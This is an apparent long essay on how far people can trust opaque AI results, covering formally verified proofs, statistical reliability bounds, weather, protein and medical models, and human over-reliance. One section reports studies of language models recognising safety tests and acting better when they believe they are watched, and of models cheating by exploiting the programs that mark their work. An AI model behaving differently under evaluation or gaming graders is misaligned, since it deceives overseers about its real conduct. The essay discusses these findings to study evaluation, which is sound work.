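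*Annals of Mathematics* asked 12 referees to examine Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid stacking of oranges. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they couldn't check all of it and had no energy left to continue. The journal published it anyway. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started a project to check every step with proof assistants, which he and a large team finished in 2014. This removed nearly all the remaining doubt but did little to help readers understand why the pyramid stacking is the densest.

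### What a proof is for

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that people argued over the four-colour theorem more because they wanted to understand a proof than because they doubted the theorem. He thought that mathematicians' job was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only one way of doing so.

He had learned this from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved many important theorems, but his papers assumed a lot of background that few people shared. Within a few years, mathematicians were leaving the subject because they thought he was finishing it off, although he believed plenty was left to do. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking,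 and many other people proved theorems in the field.

The study of foliations declined without any machine being involved, so people can also produce correct results that leave a subject worse off. The decline looks much like the pattern Tao has described, in which there are fewer seminars and collaborations after someone solves a problem with AI.

A person can check that a result is correct without understanding why it is. For example, anyone can verify that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, the mathematician Jun-Yong Park (2026) points out that understanding begins when someone writes the list forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two lists together make 10,100, and one list makes half of that. A person who has seen this can also add up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in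 a few seconds, which she wouldn't have learned from adding the numbers one at a time.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Proof assistants such as Lean now let mathematicians check proofs produced by systems they have little reason to trust. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains that an unreliable system can safely search for the proof. Its errors can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass.

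The most famous test so far came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe the flow of air and water. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards, gets longer and thinner, and breaks down in this way while its energy stays finite.

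In this flow, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem allows such a force in a proof that flows can break down, so this proof would settle the problem. It doesn't show whether a flow could break down in the same way without an outside force.

About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the argument. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost $6 million to $10 million. Checking the result takes far less computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can do it by machine, without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics.

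By 22 September, mathematicians outside OpenAI had confirmed that the Lean code passes. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it compiled as expected and that there seemed to be a consensus that the result was correct. Official acceptance takes longer, because the Clay institute's rules require a published proof and then two years of scrutiny before it awards a prize. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money.

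The same mathematicians say they have learned very little. The written proof is 166 pages long, and Gómez-Serrano complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Before the announcement, people had hoped that a solution would bring new tools for studying turbulence and the lift on aircraft wings, but the proof hasn't yet produced any. These comments came only two weeks after the announcement, though, whereas Hales's referees worked for years on a proof whose author could answer their questions. Gómez-Serrano expects that the new proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

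Some of the anger was about conduct. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been getting close to solving the problem and had solved a related one. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they also relied on Lean. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster suspects the company knew more about their approach than it has admitted, which OpenAI denies. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and explain its results, though the group will have no say in how fast the company pursues them.

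### What the Lean code leaves open

It would be natural to assume that the 166 pages are correct because the Lean code passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that this doesn't follow. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a faulty proof. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, and the old one was as wrong as ever.

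The written and Lean proofs for Navier–Stokes differ in a similar way. One lemma in the written proof limits how sharply a function can vary, given limits on the derivatives (the rate of change, the rate at which that changes, and so on) of another function. The written version needs limits on four more derivatives than it controls, while the closest Lean version needs five more, so the Lean version is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the written proof, by a different method.

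These mismatches aren't surprising, because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, even one that doesn't resemble the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. So the mismatch between the two hardly matters to an engineer who only wants to know whether flows can break down. It matters much more to a student who wants to know why. She will read the written proof, because the Lean code is even harder to learn from, and she may spend months on a step that no person or machine has checked.

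A worse problem would be a flawless proof, certified by Lean, of a theorem that doesn't mean what people think it means. For example, Lean must assign a value even to the smallest number in an empty collection, and by convention that value is 0. Suppose a mathematician defines k as the smallest number with some property and uses Lean to check that k is less than 10. If no number has the property, Lean will still accept a proof, because k is then 0 by convention.

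Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity of this kind. The task is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No computer can solve even that in general. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from settling the meaning of a particular theorem. They usually have to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which may take up a page or two when the proof takes up thousands. For a famous problem, many experts know what the statement should be.

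The risk is greater when few people check what the formal statements mean. Eigner and colleagues mention a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mostly on other AI systems to check that the meaning was preserved. The translation contained many statements that differed in meaning from the books.

The kernel could also have a bug. Developers have found and fixed errors in several proof assistants that would have let someone prove a falsehood. An AI system that tries millions of ways to get a proof accepted might be more likely than a person to find such an error. Careful users can check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. They can also have Lean list the assumptions behind a theorem, in case the proof relies on an extra axiom or a placeholder for a missing step. These precautions make it very unlikely that a false proof will be accepted. Misreading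 the theorem's statement is probably the more serious danger, because a second kernel would also accept the proof.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. Eigner and colleagues count 719, in 372 groups of related papers, while The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) gives 722. It isn't clear why the counts differ, but someone may have added files between them. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of the others could have problems.

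People have to read most of these results to check them. If each one needed even a hundredth of the effort that the 12 referees put into the proof of the Kepler conjecture, checking the whole release would take those referees nearly 30 years. The results with Lean proofs need less work, but somebody still has to confirm that each formal statement matches its title. In obscure areas of mathematics, perhaps a dozen people could do this.

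AI results can give a field new work to do. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has already led to further work by others. This is the company's own account, but it fits Thurston's story, in which the effect of a theorem depended on how well other people could use it.

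Mathematicians had started to prepare for such questions before the Navier–Stokes announcement. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June, grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* (2026) lists some of the questions behind the declaration, such as who is responsible for errors in a proof that nobody fully understands, and who deserves credit if the proof is right. According to the Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop, the declaration accepts AI as a valuable tool but holds mathematicians responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work. It also asks them to disclose clearly how they used AI.

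Lean can do much of the work of checking correctness, but it can't help mathematicians judge whether a result is original or how to interpret it. It will accept a valid proof even if the proof repeats someone else's idea without credit. The declaration can't bind a company that publishes results without a mathematician's name on them.

### Where cheap checks run out

A proof is unusual because it contains everything needed to check it. In other fields, Duede thinks the harm from opacity depends on how scientists use the system. Opacity does no harm if the system only suggests a claim that they then support by other means, which philosophers call the context of discovery. If the system's output is itself the claim, scientists need a reason to believe it, and opacity makes that reason harder to find. Philosophers call this the context of justification.

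His example of discovery is about knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic descriptions of a knot. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a number from the algebraic description, using geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there had to be some connection. The researchers then found which three measurements most affected its predictions and used them to frame a conjecture. They constructed unusual knots that disproved it, then corrected the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof doesn't refer to the network, so its validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

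Another of Duede's cases is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. The best theory had an AUC of 0.583, not much better than a coin toss, while a network trained on past earthquakes reached 0.85. The network's forecasts were quite unlike the theory's. When the researchers compared them with known physical quantities, they found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts, though geophysicists hadn't thought them relevant. Duede says that an improved theory using these quantities has to be judged by how well it explains and predicts aftershocks, not by what the network did. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with only two adjustable numbers could match the network's score. If anything, this supports Duede's point, because the finding held without the network.

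Geophysicists can't prove a theory of aftershocks the way mathematicians prove a theorem about knots. They have to wait for more earthquakes or test the theory on old ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks available to AI systems that do research. Proof assistants are at the top, followed by programs anyone can run and physical experiments. Human judgement is lower down, and a model's opinion of its own work is at the bottom. In one chemistry project, for example, the language model GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Experiments can mislead too. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab reported making dozens of new materials, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

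A check is also useful only if it takes less work than getting the result another way. Duede cites protein folding as a case where the network's output is itself the finding. A laboratory can check a predicted shape by measuring the real protein, but that can take months, and biologists use the prediction to avoid that wait. If they measured every protein, they would hardly need the network. In practice they check a few predictions and rely on the rest.

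Medicine shows most clearly that a quick check of a computation can't establish whether its result is true. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a hospital that rents one from a company could adapt Freivalds's test to confirm that the company had done the arithmetic correctly. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the company keep its weights secret. The hospital would then know that the network had produced this output from this photograph, but it would know no more than before about whether the output was true of the patient.

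Suppose the network predicts that a woman will have a heart attack within five years. No calculation on her photograph can confirm this. If her doctor waits to see, the confirmation may come too late to help her. If he treats her and she stays well, he can't tell whether the treatment worked or the network was wrong. When he decides whether to treat her, his best evidence about the prediction may be how often the network was right about other people.

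## How far past success supports trust in the next result

Suppose the doctor learns that the network made predictions for 300 other patients and was right every time. This is a good reason to take its next prediction seriously, but it doesn't show that the network never fails. A network that is wrong in one of every 200 cases on average would still have about a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases.

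### The rule of three

If a system has handled n cases without a failure, statisticians put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. After 300 successes, the bound is about 1%. This assumes that the cases are independent and that the system fails with the same probability p in each. Its chance of getting n cases right in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this good would happen less than one time in 20.

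Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody has yet seen. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none of them had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but adds that readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. A hospital that hears about missed diagnoses only when patients complain could easily count several failures among 300 recorded successes.

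The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 successes, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure also raises it substantially. A system that fails once in 300 cases has an upper bound of about 1.6%, and needs roughly 170 more successes to get back to 1%.

The cases have to be independent too. If the 300 photographs came from 30 patients, a network that got one of a patient's photographs right would probably get the other nine right as well. The record might then be little better evidence than 30 independent cases, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

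### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

For some machines, one failure in a million is far too many. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

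Littlewood and Strigini ask how anyone could show that a program is this reliable. They imagine an observer who knows only that the program has run for t hours without failing. On their calculation, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

So after 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and about one chance in 11 of another 10,000. For an even chance of another billion, the observer must first see a billion good hours, which is about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 114 years, if the copies faced separate and realistic conditions.

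An observer might have other reasons to expect a program to work, but nearly all of her confidence would have to come from those reasons. In one example, she wants a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but she can test it for only 1,000 hours. She would essentially have to believe the program had that chance before the test began.

Someone might trust a new program because the same company's earlier programs all turned out well. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. The same formula would apply to an AI company whose last ten models all proved safe, with each model counting as one trial even if people have asked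 it millions of questions.

A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, so its builders can test it under a heavier load than it will ever carry. Software has no such scale of difficulty, because it fails on particular combinations of events that may look no different from the ones it handles well. Neural networks behave in much the same way. For example, a printed patch made an image classifier label other objects as toasters.

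Backup programs help less than people expect, because some inputs are hard for everybody. If two programs each failed once in 1,000 cases and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a million cases. But in experiments where different teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together much more often than independence would imply.

Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose faults engineers fixed as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the old program's record doesn't necessarily apply to the new one. The same must be true of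 a retrained network.

Some complicated systems turn out to be extremely reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using very many of them for a long time, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could have known it in advance.

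In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by this argument but denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Computers had become fast and cheap enough for engineers to run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so the main doubt was now whether the software that ran the tests and marked the answers was correct. Testing the network on three million simulated patients would satisfy the rule of three, but it would show only how the network does on simulated patients.

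Most uses of machine learning need far less reliability than this. If a network only decides which retinal photographs a doctor should look at first, a 1% failure rate may be acceptable, and a few hundred well-chosen cases are enough evidence for that rate.

### Correcting an average with checked cases

Sometimes a researcher only needs an average, such as the share of a population that has a disease. She can then use an opaque model that makes plenty of mistakes, as long as someone checks a sample of its outputs. Gupta, Bhattacharya and Yoon (2022), in *AI and Theoretical Particle Physics*, describe the method:

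corrected average = mean prediction + mean of (true value − prediction) on the checked cases.

Suppose a network reads retinal photographs of 10,000 people and labels 30% of them as diseased. Doctors then examine another 400 people, chosen at random from the same population. The network is wrong about 32 of them, with 20 false alarms and 12 missed cases. It therefore overstates the disease rate in this sample by (20 − 12)/400, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the population is 28%.

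Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to attach a margin of error to such an estimate without any assumptions about how the model works. For an average, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N),

where n is the number of checked cases and N the number of unchecked ones. In the example this comes to about 2.9 points either way. If the researcher ignored the network and used only the doctors' 400 examinations, her margin would be about 4.4 points, and to get it down to 2.9 the doctors would have to examine about 900 people. If she ignored the doctors and treated the network's labels as facts, she would report 30% with a margin of only 0.9 points, which doesn't even include 28%.

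The correction replaces an error of unknown size with ordinary sampling error, which statisticians know how to estimate. Gupta and colleagues describe its use in simulations of quarks and gluons, where some quantities take much more computation than others. Physicists trained a program to predict the harder quantities from the easier ones, computed some of the harder ones directly, and used those to correct the average. This reduced the computation needed by between 9% and 38%. The program didn't show them how the quantities were related, but they didn't need to know that to make the correction.

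The checked cases used for the correction can't be ones the model trained on, because the model will probably make smaller errors on those. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers who plan a study as if predictions were real measurements tend to check too few cases. If the predictions are bad enough, they make the estimate worse. In the retinal example, this happens if the network is wrong about roughly a fifth of people. A later method, *PPI++* (2023), adapts to the quality of the predictions to avoid this.

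The correction fixes only the average. The researcher now has a sound estimate that 28% of the population is diseased, but the network is still wrong about 8% of individuals, and she doesn't know which ones. This may be enough for a health ministry planning how many clinics to build, but not for a patient who wants to know whether they have the disease.

### When new cases differ from old ones

The rule of three and the correction both assume that new cases resemble the ones people have checked. When they don't, statisticians call the difference a distribution shift. Some shifts are easy to deal with. Suppose the network's average error is minus 5 points among people over 65 and zero among everyone else. If 40% of the checked people are over 65, the overall correction is minus 2 points. In a retirement town where 80% of people are over 65, it should be minus 4, and a researcher who knows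 the ages can recalculate it.

This works only if the network makes the same errors about people over 65 in both places. If the town's clinic uses a different camera, the errors may differ, and no calculation on the old data will reveal this. Gupta and colleagues similarly point out that physicists looking for a faint or unfamiliar signal cannot know beforehand whether the training data covered everything relevant, and may find out only when the model fails.

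In practice, the problem is much more serious in some fields than in others, partly because people in some fields find out much sooner whether a prediction was right.

### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and the weather regularly goes beyond anything on record. Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations don't change when the temperature passes an old record. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so one might expect them to do badly when the weather goes beyond what those decades contain.

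In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above. The two versions were about equally accurate for weather around the world, but the second couldn't accurately forecast category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind. No one could have predicted this failure from its general record.

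The researchers also trained versions without the strong storms from only one ocean. These showed some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was about twice the heaviest in the training data for that region, yet the AI model GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. GraphCast, too, seems to have learned from similar events in other regions.

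*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study from 2026, in which Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with the main physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind would break local records, and by how much. The further the weather went past the old record, the larger the errors were.

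The comparison method may explain part of this. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and training pushes them towards the average of what might happen. Suppose the record for a town is 41°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40°C, so a model that gives it will miss the record if the temperature reaches 42°C. An evaluator who looks only at record-breaking days will find the model always too cool, even if its averages are exactly right.

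A forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one, so evaluators have to count false alarms too. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the physics-based model predicts records much more often than the AI models. It tends to score better if evaluators consider only events that happened, while the AI models generally score better if evaluators penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical adjustment to all the forecasts before comparing them. After that adjustment, the AI models were more informative about extremes, including records, in most settings.

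Newer AI systems produce many possible forecasts, which give users a probability for each outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these systems with the European Centre's physics-based equivalent. They tested how well forecasts made two to ten days ahead predicted when 2022 weather over land would break records from 1979 to 2021, counting both missed records and false alarms. For heat and cold, the AI systems did better at almost every forecast range, even well beyond the old records. As the records became more extreme, the AI systems' lead shrank for wind but grew for heat, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme heat records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* and confirmed it with weather station measurements.

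The stations matter because most of these studies judge forecasts against a reconstruction of past weather that is itself partly the output of a model. Van Velthoven's group re-examined older AI models that give a single forecast and found that changing the reference data could reverse the ranking. So even in weather forecasting, where the outcome is known within days, evaluators can disagree about what it was.

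The record for tropical cyclones is more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) covers forecasts of 178 cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, the researchers could compare the paths predicted by FGN, a Google model, with those from the European Centre's physics-based system. FGN's were more accurate for about 90% of the storms. But FGN also tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based system stayed closer to the reference data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but did badly on the rare typhoons that turn suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

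An official deciding which towns to evacuate therefore has good reason to use FGN's forecast of a storm's path, but much less reason to use its forecast of the peak wind to judge whether a roof will hold. The description "good at extreme weather" is too broad to support either decision.

### Proteins and their confidence scores

Biologists usually wait longer than forecasters to learn whether a prediction was right. Until then, they can use AlphaFold2's confidence scores, which rate the program's prediction for each amino acid in a protein from 0 to 100.

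In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues checked these confidence scores by comparing predictions with X-ray measurements of protein crystals. Errors were generally smaller where the scores were higher. But even the most confident predictions had errors about twice as large as those in good laboratory structures, and about 10% of these predictions had errors large enough to affect detailed work such as designing a drug. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

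A score like this helps a biologist decide which parts of a structure to check first. But it can't fully protect her against distribution shift, because the program learned both to predict shapes and to estimate its own errors from known proteins. If a new protein is unlike them, both the shape and the score may be wrong. The only way to find out whether the scores are reliable for a new kind of protein is to compare them with measured errors on proteins of that kind.

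### A trial of AI in breast screening

In breast cancer screening, it can take years to learn whether a scan was read correctly. If the radiologists miss a tumour, the woman may not find out until she feels a lump. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, is one of the best tests so far of whether an opaque program helps when mistakes can take this long to discover.

Between 2021 and 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers found between screenings, most of which doctors would hope to catch earlier. They published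 the final results in 2026.

| | With the program | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The extra cancers found by screening aren't conclusive, since some might never have harmed anyone, so the cancers found between screenings are important. There were 12% fewer of these per woman with the program, but chance could explain the difference, as the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so they could conclude that the program was not unacceptably worse. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the program.

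Evidence for a network would have to come from a trial like this to match the evidence for lithium. But the trial tested the program together with the radiologists, who still read every scan, so it doesn't show how the program performs alone. The result also depended on how these radiologists responded to the program's advice. The trial used one program in one country, with experienced staff. A hospital with different scanners, less practised radiologists or a later version of the software would be relying on its patients being similar to the Swedish ones, and would need to check its own results.

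### Black holes

Nobody can check a picture of a black hole by going there. The Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first such picture in 2019, combines radio dishes around the world to imitate a telescope the size of the Earth. The dishes are few and far apart, so the data fit many different pictures, and the researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them.

Doboszewski and Elder discuss PRIMO, a machine-learning method that learns from 30,720 simulated pictures of black holes how coarse features go together with fine ones. It produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original image, using the same data. PRIMO filled in fine detail that the telescopes couldn't record, so the accuracy of that detail depends on the simulations.

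Relying on simulations may be good enough for M87, because a clear group of them matches what astronomers observe. Researchers have also trained the method on random noise instead of simulated black holes, and it could still reconstruct black holes that were not in its training data. But no single simulation reproduces everything astronomers have measured at Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, and they don't know whether the physics, the measurements or the computing is at fault. The pictures used to train a program would probably not include an accurate one of Sagittarius A*, yet the program could still produce a sharp image.

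Doboszewski and Elder also describe networks that Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained to estimate how much matter the universe contains from the properties of a single simulated galaxy. The estimates were accurate to within about 10%, but networks trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another. Both sets were serious attempts to simulate the same universe, and it is hard to say which of them, if either, real galaxies resemble closely enough.

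Doboszewski and Elder still think astronomers can trust opaque methods under certain conditions. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should keep track of the biases their choices introduce. They should first test the method on cases where they already have answers from other sources. If they then want to use it beyond those cases, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

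In one of their examples, astronomers trained a program to find asteroid trails in old Hubble telescope pictures, using 1,488 trails that volunteers had spotted. The program found 2,487 possible new trails, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody knows how the program recognised a trail, but this hardly matters because people can recognise one too. Doboszewski and Elder would similarly allow machine learning for repeated observations of M87 at the same resolution as before, where astronomers can compare the resulting images with those from older methods.

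The condition about agreement is the hardest to meet. Two programs might agree about Sagittarius A* only because they were trained on the same simulations. Past success gives rather little support for a new and sharper picture of a black hole. Most of the support has to come from physics that people understand and from methods that don't rely on the same simulations.

### Systems that can recognise a test

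All these systems, including AlphaFold2, process test cases the same way as real ones, but some machines don't. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the laboratory test, even a thousand times, would have given no information about emissions on the road.

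Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. Language models may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial and the models have read a great deal about how people test AI. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, worked with OpenAI to measure how often models recognise tests. In one experimental run, the rate at which a model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that believing they are being tested makes models less likely to act covertly against instructions.

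The experiment doesn't show that these models had a plan to deceive anyone. A model might behave better in a test because the test resembles examples it has seen in which good behaviour was the right answer. But the reason makes little difference to someone estimating how the model will behave in use.

When a model recognises some of its safety tests, the loss of evidence depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose a model passes 300 tests and recognises about 20% of them, and the recognised tests provide no evidence. If it recognises tests at random, about 240 informative tests remain, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.25% instead of 1%. But suppose only 60 of the 300 tests give it a real opportunity to misbehave, for example by leaving a password where it can find it. Those are also the tests most likely to look like traps. If the model recognises exactly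 those 60, no informative tests remain, because the other 240 passes show only that it behaves well when it has no real opportunity to misbehave.

It is also hard to know how often models recognise that they are being tested. Researchers usually judge this from what a model writes while it reasons, but models don't always mention what influences their answers, so one could recognise a test without writing anything about it.

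A related problem affects tests of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A model cheats if, for instance, it exploits a flaw in the program that marks its work instead of doing the task. METR didn't regard the figures as robust.

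The two ends of that range differ by a factor of more than 20, though they describe the same model doing the same tasks. More trials wouldn't bring them closer together, because the gap comes from how success is defined. The lower figure is the one to use for judging whether the model can do a week's work without cheating. The higher one might be more useful for judging what it could do if it ignored the rules, although skill at fooling a marking program isn't the same as skill at the task.

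Computational reliabilists can accommodate this, since Durán defines reliability over an appropriate range of cases. If the system can distinguish tests from real use, the tests don't cover an appropriate range. But reliabilists then need some other way to find out how the system behaves in real use, which is much harder than it was for a retinal network with fixed weights.

A company could check real work instead of staging tests. It could let a model answer its customers, record everything, and afterwards pick 300 answers at random for people to examine. Since nobody chooses the cases until the model has finished, the model can't behave well only on the ones that people will check. If all 300 are sound, the company can again conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1%, at least for this kind of work and for failures that the examiners can see.

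This protects well against common failures but very little against a rare one. Suppose the model would cause serious harm in only one situation, which comes up once in 100,000 tasks. A random sample of 300 would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the company would need to examine about 300,000 answers, and the situation would probably have already come up by the time the model had produced that many.

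## Whether people can tell when to rely on a machine

A hospital can test a diagnostic program thoroughly and still get little benefit from it, because its doctors may ignore the program when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. How much trust a system deserves depends on how often it is right about cases like the one in question, but people may trust it more or less for other reasons, such as how fluently it writes or whether it made an embarrassing mistake last week.

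People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong outputs, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Both terms describe outcomes, so a doctor who accepts a rare wrong diagnosis from an excellent program has over-relied on it, even if accepting it was reasonable. Páez points out that trust also depends on people's goals and how much risk they will tolerate, so two doctors with the same evidence may trust a program to different degrees.

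### Which advice to override

Suppose a program examines 100 X-rays for fractures and is right on 90 of them, while a doctor working alone is right on 80. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on about 72 X-rays, only the program on about 18, only the doctor on about 8, and neither on about 2, so they will disagree on about 26. If the doctor then sees the program's answers and makes the final decisions, the number of correct decisions will be 90, plus one for each wrong answer she overrides and minus one for each right answer she overrides.

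| What the doctor does | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Always follows her own judgement | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Overrides ten answers, choosing well | 7 | 3 | 94 |
| Overrides ten answers, choosing badly | 2 | 8 | 84 |
| Overrides only wrong answers | 8 | 0 | 98 |

To beat the program, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides. The program is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, so if she chose which ones to override at random, she would be right in fewer than a third of them on average.

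The joint score can also rise without the doctor getting any better at spotting errors. If she overrode 13 answers at random, she would score about 85. If she then stopped overriding because the screen looked smarter, she would score 90 while accepting every one of the program's mistakes. An experiment that reports only the joint score therefore can't show whether people got better at judging the program's answers or just deferred to it more often.

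### Explanations and wrong advice

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people decide when to override a machine, since a doctor who sees that advice rests on a silly reason can reject it. In early experiments, people who received explained advice did better than people working alone, but worse than the program alone. In one test of spotting fake reviews, people alone scored 51%, the program alone 87%, and the two together 75%.

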